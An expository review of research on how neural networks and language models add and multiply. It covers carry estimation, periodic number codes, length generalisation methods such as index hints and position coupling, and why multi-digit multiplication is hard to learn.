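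If the model's estimate of *Φ* is slightly noisy, the model should make mistakes mainly when *Φ* is close to a whole number. As expected, Wen and colleagues found that errors were common near 1 and 2 and rare near 1.5. A noise level (standard deviation) of about 0.05 fitted the results best. The table shows how that much noise would affect the carry into the hundreds column.

| Sum | *Φ* | Correct carry | Chance of a wrong carry |
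|---|---|---|---|
| 123 + 392 + 136 | 1.51 | 1 | Almost 0% |
| 347 + 256 | 1.03 | 1 | 27% |
| 347 + 252 | 0.99 | 0 | 42% |
| 347 + 253 | 1.00 | 1 | 50% |

These percentages are only illustrative, because the noise level comes from much longer sums and models probably add three-digit numbers more precisely. Such a method would have trouble with long carry chains because each extra column that adds up to 9 can bring *Φ* ten times closer to the threshold, so no fixed level of precision is enough for every length. With two random long numbers, *Φ* is within 0.05 of 1 for about one column in ten, so a noisy estimate would still get most digits right. The faulty rule that looks only one column to the right also gets most digits right, though the noisy estimate's errors would vary more.

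Further tests suggest that the carry is the main source of error. The model got 86.3% of digits right. Wen and colleagues then calculated each digit from the column total and carry they read from the model's activations, and got 86.7% right. Replacing the carry with the correct one raised this to 96.0%, while replacing the column total with the correct one raised it only to 90.5%. Pushing the activations towards a higher carry also changed the digit the model wrote, and a smaller push was enough when the activations started near a threshold. Most of this evidence concerns the final layer, and the team did not trace a full circuit for calculating the carry.

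### How training on text produces number codes

These waves appear because of the text a model trains on, and some require very little learning. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in the number codes of every model they examined, including simple word-association models that predate modern chatbots. They found the same waves in a count of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers such as 50 and 100 more often than 47 or 103.

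A model's code for numbers can contain a wave that doesn't help the model tell them apart. Fu and colleagues trained several networks with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens, then tested whether a simple classifier could read a number's last digit from its code. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a transformer scored 85. An LSTM had an even stronger wave with a period of 10 but did no better than guessing. They also proved that reading the last digit this way requires such a wave, but that the wave alone is not enough.

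Models learn useful codes for numbers partly from context, such as the surrounding words and other numbers nearby. Fu and colleagues showed this by changing the training text. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before, the waves remained but the last digit could no longer be read from the codes. When they swapped whole sequences of numbers between passages, so that the numbers no longer fitted the surrounding words, the transformer's score fell from 85 to 29.

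This is a reason not to infer a method from waves alone. The evidence from GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Llama is stronger because researchers changed the waves in those models and observed the effect on answers.

When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-small on sums from random starting weights, it reached 54% accuracy. With number codes from a pretrained model and everything else trained from scratch, it reached 100% in all five runs. The pretrained codes supplied an inductive bias that made an accurate method much easier to find, even though pretraining had not taught the new network any sums.

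### Frequent numbers and memorised sums

Models may also remember some sums. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that GPT-J and similar models were much more accurate on arithmetic problems whose numbers occurred often in the models' training text. The models may have memorised common sums, or they may have learned better internal representations of common numbers, which would help with any sum that contained them. Common numbers also tend to be small or round, so the sums may have been easier for the models, as they are for people.

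In late 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues separated weight components that models use for many inputs from more specialised ones that are important for reciting memorised text. Suppressing the specialised components reduced recitation and also harmed arithmetic and the recall of facts, but had little effect on logical reasoning. They attribute the harm to arithmetic to its dependence on narrow, specialised directions in the weights, whether or not a model has memorised the particular problem. A group of 28 neurons that does most of the adding in one layer would fit that description.

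A model can memorise parts of a calculation and still have a general method. Long addition relies on memorised single-digit sums, such as 6 + 9 = 15. A feature that links last digits of 6 and 9 with an answer ending in 5 is a memorised fact of this kind. It applies to both 36 + 59 and 216 + 149, whereas a stored answer to 36 + 59 would help with only that sum.

### Do many heuristics make an algorithm?

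Nikankin and colleagues place pretrained language models between memorisation and a robust algorithm, because each neuron applies a narrow rule and the combination, which they call a "bag of heuristics", sometimes fails. They use "algorithm" to mean a procedure that works for every input, and they argue that no bag of heuristics is likely to do so for arithmetic.

There is also a good case for calling this method an algorithm. The networks that add modulo 113 also combine several partial scores, none of them reliable by itself, and they are right every time. Many of the heuristics are also less crude than the name suggests. A neuron that responds whenever a difference falls between 150 and 180, as 226 − 68 does, needs an estimate of the difference, and one that responds whenever a sum is odd needs the correct remainder after division by 2. These are intermediate results of a calculation,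 and if they are all correct and leave only one candidate, that candidate must be the right answer.

Real models do not meet that condition. Llama 3.1 8B, with 98% accuracy, gets about 200 of the 10,000 sums wrong, and GPT-J gets nearly 2,000 wrong. With random sampling off, the same errors recur every time, so they are not occasional slips. By the strict definition, neither model has an algorithm for adding numbers from 0 to 99, however systematic its method may be.

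That verdict depends partly on how strongly the right signals outweigh the wrong ones. If further training made the signal for the correct total clearly the strongest in every case, the same arrangement of neurons would become an exact algorithm for this range. GPT-2-XL came close, with 99.7% accuracy after training on sums. The arrangement still would not extend to arbitrarily long numbers, because the codes cover only numbers that fit in one token. Longer numbers need another mechanism to line up the tokens and pass carries between them.

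## Adding numbers longer than those seen in training

Adding numbers too long for a single token requires a rule that works column by column. To test whether a network has learned such a rule, researchers usually train it on numbers up to a certain length and test it on longer ones. Memorised answers and many partial rules fail on the longer numbers. But a network that succeeds up to any particular length could still have learned a quus-like rule, which matches addition up to some point and then gives different answers.

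A transformer with a good method for short sums can still fail on longer ones for at least three reasons:

- *Unfamiliar positions.* Many transformers learn a separate vector for each position in the text. If the training sums are short, training never adjusts the vectors for later positions.
- *Matching digits.* In "347+256", the two units digits are four places apart, but in "1347+2256" they are five places apart. A network that has learned to look four places back from the last digit would find the plus sign instead of the 7.
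- *Longer carries.* A carry may have to pass through more columns than any carry in training did. A network can work out many carries in parallel, but it may have learned to do so only for short chains.

### The Neural GPU

Kaiser and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, reported an early success with the Neural GPU, which is not a transformer. The network stores a sum in a grid of vectors and updates the grid by applying the same small filters at every position. It repeats this update once for each symbol in the input, so longer sums get more steps.

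A neural network called the Neural GPU trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits (binary digits), moving to longer numbers as it mastered shorter ones. It then made no errors on test sums of 2,000-bit numbers (about 600 decimal digits). An LSTM with attention, trained in the same way, got 73% of 25-bit sums right and no 100-bit sums. The Neural GPU result came from the best of 729 training runs with different settings and random seeds, and usually only a few runs reached 2,000 bits.

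A year later, Price, Zaremba and Sutskever tested such networks on sums with long carries in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016). The networks got more than 99% of long random sums right, but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 columns in binary or about six in decimal. A carry through 20 columns has roughly a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in random binary sums. Most of these networks had therefore learned a shortcut that random sums were unlikely to expose, however long the numbers were.

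Including long carries in the training data helped networks only with numbers no longer than those they were trained on. Networks trained on 20-digit numbers could usually handle carries through 20 columns, but not through 30.

Price and colleagues trained 1,121 networks on decimal addition, changing only the random seed. For each one, they measured how long a carry had to be before the network was wrong more than half the time. This limit was between 7 and 9 digits for 94% of the networks. For another 5.5% it was at least 33 digits, and the highest was 112. From a rough extrapolation, they estimated that finding a network that could carry through 1,000 digits would take 200 million training runs.

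One network multiplied random 100-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy. It also multiplied 2 by 2 correctly, but gave a wrong answer when 99 zeros preceded each 2.

### Reversed digits and written steps

Later researchers concentrated on transformers and began by changing how sums were written in the training data. In *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers*, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a network with 10.6 million parameters on sums in several formats. One format reversed the answer, so that 128 + 367 gave 594 instead of 495. The network could then produce the units digit first and use each digit it had written to work out the next carry. Another format, called a scratchpad, spelled out every column and carry before the answer.

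Both changes made addition much easier to learn. The small network never reached 100% accuracy on three-digit sums with the ordinary format, but it did with the other formats. The largest GPT-3 model, trained further on 1,000 sums, scored 34% with ordinary answers, 80.9% with reversed answers and 99.5% with the detailed scratchpad.

Neither change helped with longer numbers. A network trained on ordinary sums of up to seven digits could not add eight-digit numbers. One trained on reversed sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers could not add two-digit numbers, which are shorter than some of its training examples.

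The scratchpad errors show that a network trained on numbers of up to three digits could add columns and carry, but could not keep track of a fourth digit. Given 8465 + 3541, it copied the numbers as 846 and 351, added those correctly and answered 1197. When Lee and colleagues supplied every intermediate step, leaving only the final answer to copy out, it wrote 1206 instead of 12006.

Reversing the answer may not lead a network to learn the school method either. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained similar networks to add four numbers between 0 and 999. The networks learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, whichever order they wrote the digits in, and they learned faster with ordinary answers than with reversed ones. When the researchers replaced the thousands digit in reversed answers with a random one, the networks failed to learn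 the lower digits, even though they wrote those digits first. Zhao and colleagues suggest that networks first learn the strongest correlation in the data, which here is between the leading digits of the numbers and the leading digits of the answer. Reversal may have helped Lee and colleagues' networks but not these because Lee and colleagues used sums of two numbers instead of four.

### Short programs and index hints

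The full conjecture in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* is that a transformer is likely to handle longer inputs under three conditions:

1. One transformer, with the same weights, can apply the rule to inputs of every length.
2. The rule has a short program in RASP-L, the programming language of easily learned operations.
3. The training data are varied enough that no shorter program fits them and then fails on other inputs.

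Counting meets these conditions. Given 2 and 5, a network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5, and a short program can do this by repeatedly adding one until it reaches 5. Transformers trained on sequences of up to 60 numbers counted almost perfectly on sequences of up to 150, the longest tested. When all the training sequences had the same length, the networks failed on other lengths, as expected from the third condition.

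Ordinary addition fails the second condition because it requires lining up columns. Transformers trained on it did no better than chance on inputs at least five tokens longer than in training. Unfamiliar positions cannot explain this failure, because the researchers placed the training sums at varying points in the text so that every position vector was trained.

They then added index hints, letters that mark the columns. With hints, 347 + 256 becomes a3b4c7 + a2b5c6, and the reversed answer is c3b0a6. A network can now find matching digits by looking for the same letter, and addition has a RASP-L program. The program is short for reversed answers and much longer for ordinary ones, because the first digit of an ordinary answer may depend on every column.

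With hints, networks could add random numbers longer than those seen in training, whether they wrote the answer in the usual order or in reverse, starting with the ones digit. The researchers also trained 20 networks at each of several training lengths and tested them on 50-digit sums with the longest possible carry chains. Most networks that wrote answers in reverse got these sums right once the training numbers went beyond 40 digits, but all those that used the usual order failed. Networks using the usual order succeeded, even on the longest chains, when they were trained on carry chains of every length equally often.

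These results fit the conjecture well, although going from just over 40 digits to 50 is a modest extension. The conjecture also doesn't explain how a network adds, because a network could succeed without running anything like the RASP-L program. A short program may exist for a task even if nobody has found one.

### Encoding each digit's place

Designers can put the same information into the position vectors instead of adding letters to the text. In 2024, Sean McLeish and colleagues wrote all numbers units first and gave each digit a vector for its place within its own number. The units digits of both numbers therefore shared a vector, as did the tens digits. Networks trained on numbers of up to 20 digits reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit sums.

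Hanseul Cho and colleagues published a related method, position coupling, the same year. It gives digits with the same place value the same position number, so the 7, the 6 and the final 3 in 347 + 256 = 603 share a position. Networks trained on numbers of up to 30 digits could add numbers of up to 200 digits. Both methods start the numbering at a random point during training, so the network has already trained on the large position numbers that long sums need. *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* (2024) combines position coupling with written steps to add more than two numbers.

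A network's success at adding longer numbers can depend on chance. In 2024, Yongchao Zhou and colleagues combined reversed digits, index hints and improved position encodings. Their best networks trained on up to 40 digits and scored above 98% on 100-digit sums, but accuracy on long sums varied widely between networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Method | Longest numbers in training | Longest numbers added accurately | Ratio |
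|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary format | 7 digits | 7 digits | 1 |
| Detailed scratchpad | 3 digits | 3 digits | 1 |
| Index hints and reversed answers, longest carries | just over 40 digits | 50 digits | about 1.2 |
| Hints, reversed answers and improved position encodings | 40 digits | 100 digits | 2.5 |
| Vectors for each digit's place | 20 digits | 100 digits | 5 |
| Position coupling | 30 digits | 200 digits | 6.7 |

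Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, likewise say that such methods work up to two to seven times the training length, and that accuracy falls quickly as numbers get longer.

Even at these lengths, random sums seldom test long carries. A partial rule that lost every carry passing through three or more columns that add up to 9 would still get about 91% of random 200-digit sums right, because only about 9% contain such a carry. The 50-digit test with the longest possible carries uses shorter numbers but is much harder to pass with a partial rule.

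Writing out the steps can also help a network add numbers longer than those it was trained on, if the format is suitable. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) describes two scratchpad formats that let transformers do this. The format with stricter requirements for how the sum is laid out worked on much longer numbers than the other.

### Four stages of failure in a minimal GPT

A single score on longer sums doesn't show what went wrong. Shintani studied the errors of a minimal GPT, a transformer with one layer and vectors of 16 numbers. Its training data contained all 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers, which cover the whole column table, so a missing entry can't explain its failure on three-digit sums. Shintani found four problems. After extra training reduced one, the next became visible.

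Shintani's network got 92.0% of two-digit sums right in the usual layout, such as 49 + 07 = 056. When the same sums had an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049 + 007 = 0056, it got 0.08% right. With simplified versions of position coupling or place-based vectors, it got at most 0.02% of these right. Training on both layouts raised accuracy on the longer layout to 44.3% but lowered it on the usual layout to 58.9%. The published methods may do better, since Shintani tested only simplified versions in a tiny network.

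The sum of two two-digit numbers is at most 198, so its hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column produces a carry and 0 otherwise. The network seemed to have learned to write this carry in the hundreds place instead of adding the hundreds digits. This rule works for every training sum, but for 289 + 173 = 462 it gives a hundreds digit of 1 instead of 4. Extra examples aimed at this mistake made the network favour the right digit, while the same amount of ordinary extra data did not.

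The network now often got the top two digits right, but when it did, it got both lower digits right less than 10% of the time. Training on the lower digits together with the correct upper ones helped most, while training on the upper or lower digits alone helped less.

In a larger, two-layer network, at least 95% of the remaining wrong answers with correct top digits were wrong only in the tens digit. The network tended to make that digit too small when the tens did not carry into the hundreds, and too large when they did.

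The table gives accuracy on real three-digit sums after successive additions to the training data.

| Training | No carry into the hundreds, e.g. 241 + 320 | Carry into the hundreds, e.g. 289 + 173 | Carry into the thousands, e.g. 782 + 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums in both layouts | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| With examples aimed at the hundreds digit | 3.3% | 4.5% | 2.5% |
| Later stage, with control examples | 31.0% | 41.6% | 39.0% |
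| Later stage, with lower and upper digits together | 54.1% | 70.0% | 58.5% |
| Larger network, with examples aimed at the tens digit | 79.7% | 85.5% | 82.2% |

The last network was still wrong on about one sum in six, after training designed to correct each fault. The order of the stages may be different in larger models or with other formats. The hundreds digit shows how a network can learn a shortcut even from a complete set of two-digit sums, because "write the carry" and "add the hundreds and the carry" give the same digit in all of them.

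### Agents that move around a grid

A person adding on paper repeats the same few actions for each column, so longer numbers require no new skill. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025), in *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, built a network that works similarly. It acts as an agent on an unlimited grid of cells, with the sum written in one row. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol there, and moves to a neighbouring cell or stops.

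The network's only memory between steps is a vector *h*. For each symbol *x*, it has three matrices of learned weights, *A*, *B* and *C*. One step is

new *h* = *A*[*x*] *h*

scores for what to write = *B*[*x*] *h*

scores for where to move = *C*[*x*] *h*

and the agent takes the action with the highest score. Since it reads one cell at a time, it needs no position vectors, and it can take as many steps as the sum requires.

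The agent trains on traces of a hand-written program that adds by the school method. Each trace lists what the program read, what it wrote and where it moved, but not its internal state. The network therefore has to learn what to remember, such as a digit from the first number or a carry.

The best network trained on 225 decimal traces of numbers of up to three digits made no errors on numbers of up to 2,450 digits, the length at which the computer ran out of memory. In the 2026 work, 250 traces were enough to reach 5,000 digits, the limit the researchers had set. Adding two 5,000-digit numbers made only of 9s took 50,070,010 consecutive steps, all correct. That is about 10,000 steps per column, presumably because the agent keeps moving between the two numbers.

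Papazov and colleagues tested random numbers and every pair of numbers made of a single repeated digit, such as 777… + 444…. These tests leave out almost all sums in which a carry passes through a long run of columns that each add up to 9. Random sums almost never contain such a run. In a sum of repeated digits, every column has the same digit total, so if the columns add up to 9, there is no carry to pass along.

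The researchers grouped similar values of *h* into a small number of states, which turned the network into an explicit table of rules. They then proved that these rules add numbers of any length correctly, using proofs written by the AI model GPT-6 Astra. The result applies to the network itself only if its vectors always stay close enough to these states. Tests support that assumption but cannot fully establish it.

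Training was not fully reliable. Results depended on the learning-rate schedule, longer training sometimes didn't help, and one variant of the network could not fit even small sets of decimal traces. Two standard recurrent networks also reached 5,000 digits on binary addition, so the success does not depend on this particular network. Papazov and colleagues attribute this success to combining a network that can track a state, an unlimited grid and traces of the steps.

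### A transformer that repeats one step

Looped transformers also repeat a step. In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) used one to evaluate expressions with brackets, modulo 10. On each pass, the network replaces the innermost brackets with their value, and it stops when no brackets remain. For example, ((2 + 3) × 4) becomes (5 × 4) and then 0, the last digit of 20.

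The network had only 924 parameters and trained on expressions with one or two levels of brackets. It then correctly evaluated all 100 test expressions at each depth from 3 to 30, with inputs of up to 18,085 tokens. All ten training runs converged. The same design worked for logical formulas and for operations on lists, where nine of ten runs converged.

Repeating a step was not enough to produce this result. An ordinary looped transformer with the same training and number of passes scored 100% at depth 2 but 10% at depth 3, no better than guessing. That score comes from the one run in five that learned the training depths well.

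The new design differs in how it handles brackets. It keeps running totals that give the depth of each part of the expression, and it restricts attention to one innermost bracket at a time. The network still has to learn in training which symbols raise or lower the depth, how to route the digits and operators, and the result of each small calculation.

This is perfect generalisation to longer expressions, but not to longer numbers, because every value is a single digit and nothing carries from one column to the next. Ito and colleagues say their design does not directly support long addition with carries.

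### How much of the algorithm is built in?

These systems may succeed because people supplied much of the solution. Index hints and position coupling identify which digits belong together, which is one of the hardest parts of addition for a transformer. The grid agent copies a program that already adds correctly, and the bracket network has a built-in mechanism for finding the next calculation. These results do not show that an ordinary transformer trained on sums and their answers would discover the same methods.

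That objection is right about what the experiments show, but no learner could satisfy it if it means starting with no bias at all. For binary addition, where the correct program has 11 internal states, Papazov and colleagues built a controller with 14 that matches every training trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones. Even a complete set of traces up to that length would not rule out the faulty controller, so something other than the data has to favour the correct one.

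Some of the networks were large enough to represent the faulty controller, yet five of the six larger set-ups for binary addition reached 5,000 digits. The researchers don't know exactly why training favoured the general rule. They also proved that no general method can take any two such agents and compute a length beyond which further testing is unnecessary.

One argument for training on step-by-step traces is that no learning method can identify every computable function from examples of inputs and outputs alone, as E. Mark Gold proved in 1967. The theorem doesn't rule out learning addition from answers alone, but it is a reason to give a general learner more information. People get such information too, since teachers usually demonstrate long addition instead of just listing problems and answers.

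How much a network has to discover depends on which parts of the method its design supplies. Position coupling shows which digits to add, but not when to carry. The grid traces show every digit the program writes, but the learner has to infer the carry. The earlier recursive Neural Programmer-Interpreter also learned decimal addition with a proof of correctness, but its training data marked where each part of the program called another and returned, which left less for the network to discover.

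A network can benefit from information about the structure of addition without being given the whole algorithm. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) gave a transformer an attention mask, an adjustable setting that initially favours attention between matching columns. They trained it on 4,000 of the million pairs of three-digit numbers (0.4%). The mask raised accuracy on the remaining pairs from 1.0% to 60.4%, although it didn't supply the addition table or the rule for carrying. Building the same pattern into the starting weights gave at most 2.1%, apparently because training soon overwrote it. The experiment did not test longer numbers.

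An input format that helps with one task can hinder another. When Price and colleagues aligned the columns of the two numbers, the Neural GPU learned addition more easily but had more trouble with multiplication.

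## Why multi-digit multiplication is hard to learn

In long addition, each column combines two digits and a carry. Long multiplication multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, then adds these partial products column by column, so a single digit of the answer can depend on the whole input. For example, 47 × 83 = 3,901 requires four partial products.

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit written | Carry out |
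|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 × 3 = 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| Tens | 4 × 3 + 7 × 8 = 68 | 2 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 4 × 8 = 32 | 7 | 39 | 9 | 3 |
| Thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

In 47 × 83 = 3,901, the last digit follows from 7 × 3 alone, and 4 × 8 nearly determines the first. Of the 100 products of a number in the forties and a number in the eighties, 78 start with 3 and the rest with 4. The middle digits, 9 and 0, depend on all four input digits, and replacing 47 with 46 changes both, giving 3,818. Multiplying two four-digit numbers can also produce a carry as large as 35, whereas adding two numbers never produces a carry above 1.

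Neural networks have often learned the outer digits and failed on the middle ones. There are three possible explanations, which are easy to confuse:

- *The network cannot represent the method.* No choice of weights would make it multiply correctly.
- *Training does not find the method.* Suitable weights exist, but training settles on others.
- *The format hides the method.* The way the numbers are written makes the right calculation hard to learn, and another layout would make it easier.

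A failure alone is consistent with all three explanations. If a network of the same design succeeds after different training, the design can represent the method. If changing only how the numbers are written lets the network succeed, the original format was at least part of the problem.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known study of the problem, *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), found that GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and ChatGPT 55%. These scores are out of date, since GPT-6.1 Sol made no mistakes multiplying numbers of up to 20 digits in Mohsenvand's 2026 test. But the study's methods and its explanation of the errors are still influential.

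Dziri and colleagues describe each calculation as a computation graph, in which every value is a node and arrows lead to it from the values that produce it. In the graph for 47 × 83, the digits 7 and 3 lead to 21, which leads to the final digit 1 and the carry 2. The graph's depth is the number of steps on its longest path. Its average parallelism is the number of nodes divided by the depth, which roughly measures how many values a solver must handle at once. The models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero as problems grew and average parallelism rose.

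To predict which digits a model could get right without the full calculation, the researchers used relative information gain:

relative information gain = (*H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *X*)) / *H*(*Y*)

Here *H*(*Y*) is the entropy of an output digit *Y*, meaning its uncertainty in bits, and *H*(*Y* | *X*) is the uncertainty that remains given the input digits *X*. A value of 1 means that *X* determines *Y*, and 0 means that *X* gives no information about *Y*.

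The last digit of the product of two random numbers has an entropy of 3.03 bits. Knowing the last digit of only one of the numbers reduces this to 2.36 bits on average. If that digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9, the product can still end in any of the ten digits (3.32 bits). An even digit other than 0 leaves five possibilities (2.32 bits), a 5 leaves two (1 bit) and a 0 leaves one (0 bits). The relative information gain is therefore (3.03 − 2.36)/3.03 = 0.22. Knowing both last digits raises it to 1.

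| Digit of the answer | Known input digits | Gain, two-digit numbers | Gain, five-digit numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Both first digits | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Second | Both first digits | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Second to last | Both last digits | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Last | Both last digits | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For digits further from the ends of the answer, Dziri and colleagues list no pair of input digits with a gain above 0.01. As expected from these figures, models often got the first and last digits right even when the answer as a whole was wrong.

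The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million products, covering every size up to three digits by three and four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on new products of the same sizes, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Three further attempts did not solve the problem:

- *Written steps.* They trained GPT-3 on worked solutions, or scratchpads, for numbers of up to three digits by two. It was again nearly perfect on those sizes and failed on larger ones.
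- *Longer training.* They trained GPT-3 on problems and answers for 420,000 updates, at a cost of $50,000, and separately on worked solutions for 30,000 updates. Both runs continued long after accuracy on familiar sizes had levelled off, but neither produced grokking.
- *One token per digit.* To check whether tokens that hold several digits were to blame, they trained GPT-2 XL from scratch on 90 million products with a separate token for each digit. It still failed on products of three-digit numbers, although its training data included that size.

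To see where the correct answers came from, Dziri and colleagues checked how often the sub-calculations in each problem had appeared in training. Those behind correct answers had appeared significantly more often than those behind wrong ones. They concluded that the models matched fragments of familiar calculations instead of applying a general procedure.

That is only a correlation, and common sub-calculations may also be easier. Anyone who multiplies correctly also reuses memorised facts such as 7 × 3 = 21. The drop in accuracy on larger numbers is better evidence against a general procedure. When the model multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, a size missing from the scratchpad training, 82.3% of its correct final answers came with at least one error in the calculation it had written out. The written steps therefore can't fully explain those answers, and Dziri and colleagues suspect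 that the model had memorised some products before fine-tuning.

They also offer a mathematical argument. If each of *n* independent steps has a probability *ε* of error, the chance that all are right is (1 − *ε*)^*n*. A small error rate therefore matters more in longer calculations, as it does for a person doing long addition. The argument doesn't explain why a network makes errors in the first place.

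The paper suggests that transformers may have inherent limits on such tasks, but it also notes that they can in principle express every task it tested. Several kinds of training failed to find a general method in its experiments, which does not show that transformers cannot represent one.

### The outer digits come first

In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B to multiply numbers with three to five digits, and measured accuracy on each digit of the answer. The models got more than 95% of the first and last digits right, but accuracy on the middle digits fell to about 10%, the level of guessing. The pattern was the same with 6,480 training examples as with 64,800.

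Their explanation is that models learn rules that use as few input digits as possible. To test such a rule, they keep some input digits, replace the rest with zeros, multiply, and check how often a given digit of the answer is right. For 47 × 83, keeping only the units gives 7 × 3 = 21, which has the right last digit but the wrong tens digit. Keeping only the tens gives 40 × 80 = 3,200, which has the right first digit but the wrong hundreds digit. On this account, models first learn the simple rules for the first and last digits of the answer, and use more input digits only when that is needed to reduce the remaining errors, which is a form of simplicity bias.

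Other experiments support this order. Zhao and colleagues trained transformers to multiply a 50-digit number by a single digit, and the networks learned the answer's digits from both ends at once. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) found that a network multiplying five-digit numbers by one digit learned the first and last digits of the answer much faster than the others.

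Deng and colleagues conclude that language models learn a hierarchy of symbol patterns, not the algorithm of multiplication, but the order in which models learn these patterns can't establish that. The last rule in the hierarchy uses every input digit and is always right, so a network that learned it would multiply correctly. Some networks that do learn to multiply four-digit numbers also learn the outer digits first and work inwards. The results fit the explanation that networks learn easy partial rules first and may stop there.

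The same study compared ways of writing out the calculation, apparently for two-digit numbers.

| Written method | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 73.1% |
| Standard multiplication | 3 | 86.3% |
| Repeated addition | 3 | 91.3% |
| Lattice method | 5 | 94.4% |
| Egyptian multiplication | 8 | 98.3% |

Egyptian multiplication works by doubling. To multiply 47 by 83, someone can write 83 as 64 + 16 + 2 + 1, double 47 repeatedly, and add the four multiples needed: 3,008 + 752 + 94 + 47 = 3,901. Deng and colleagues found that accuracy was higher when the possible results of each step varied less. The number of steps was not the only factor, because standard multiplication and repeated addition both had three.

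### The same network with and without guidance

The clearest evidence that training can be the obstacle comes from Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* They trained a transformer with two layers and four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, with every number written units digit first. After standard training on problems and answers, the network got about 81% of individual digits right but only about 1% of whole products. Its error on the middle digits stopped falling, and neither training for 60 passes through the data nor using 12 layers helped.

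They then trained the small network with implicit chain of thought. At first, its examples included written steps. For 12 × 34, these were the partial results 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After each pass through the data, the training program deleted eight more tokens from the start of the steps, until only the problem and answer remained. The network gradually had to do internally what it had previously written out. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

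Both networks had the same architecture and the same final task, so the standard network had enough layers and attention heads, but ordinary training did not find suitable weights. The successful network's perfect score on 1,000 products doesn't prove that it is always right. A test of that size could miss an error rate of 0.3%, or about 240,000 of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

### How the network stores partial products

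Bai and colleagues examined how the successful network combines so many pairs of digits with only two layers. It uses positions in the text as storage:

1. *Store.* At each position after the start of the second number, attention heads in the first layer collect information about pairs of digits, one from each number. The vector at that position then holds what the network needs for their partial product.
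2. *Retrieve.* When the network is about to write a digit of the answer, heads in the second layer read from the few positions that hold the relevant pairs.

For example, the answer's hundreds digit depends on three partial products from its own column: hundreds × units, tens × tens and units × hundreds. The network stores the first at the position of the second number's units digit and the other two at the position of that number's hundreds digit. The answer's hundreds digit also depends on the carry from the tens column, and the network stores the digit pairs for that column at the position where it writes the answer's units digit. A position can therefore hold information largely unrelated to the digit printed there.

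A head that attends to two digits produces a weighted sum of their codes. The sum identifies the pair, so later parts of the network can compute the product. The codes use waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, like those in networks that add.

The evidence for this mechanism comes from attention patterns, changes to input digits, and information that a simple probe could read from the activations. Bai and colleagues did not ablate the storage positions, so the evidence is weaker than for modular addition.

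Bai and colleagues next tested the explanation by probing the networks for each column's total, which they call a running sum. This total determines both the column's digit and its carry. In the table for 47 × 83, for example, the tens column has a total of 70, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 7. The probe could read the running sum much more accurately from the successful network than from the one with standard training.

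They therefore added a second objective to standard training. As well as predicting the next digit, the network had to let a simple linear formula read the running sum from each of two attention heads. The training program minimised

prediction error + *λ* × average squared error of the running sums

where *λ* sets the weight of the second objective. The two-layer network now reached 99% accuracy, with no written steps at any stage. This again supports the explanation that training fails to find the method. It also shows how much help the network needed, because the researchers had to know which intermediate result was missing.

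### Running sums in written steps

A scratchpad can also leave out the same intermediate result. The small transformer in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) learned to break 983 × 43 into the partial products 36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9. It usually formed partial products correctly but failed when it had to add as many as nine of them in a single step, and it scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication.

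*Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count* avoids this by adding one partial product at a time. For 37 × 925, the steps list 185, 74 and 333, then the running totals 185, 925 and 34,225, all with their digits reversed. Combined with position labels that show which digits correspond, this format helped transformers multiply numbers longer than those in training. Dziri and colleagues used a scratchpad that added all the partial products in a final line. Its failure on larger numbers may therefore be due more to the steps they chose than to written steps in general.

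### What a transformer can represent

Bai and colleagues' result concerns numbers of one length. For numbers of any length, there may be a limit on what a transformer can do without written steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this for binary multiplication in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, using a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads from only one position at a time.

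Amiri and colleagues start their argument from sensitivity, the number of input bits that would each change a given output bit if flipped alone. The middle bits of a product are especially sensitive. They proved that this kind of transformer, with a fixed number of layers and heads, needs a number of written steps at least proportional to *N* to produce the middle bit of the product of two *N*-bit numbers. They also found a method that produces the whole product in about *N* log *N* steps, fewer than the roughly *N*² of the school method. Addition needs no written steps in this model.

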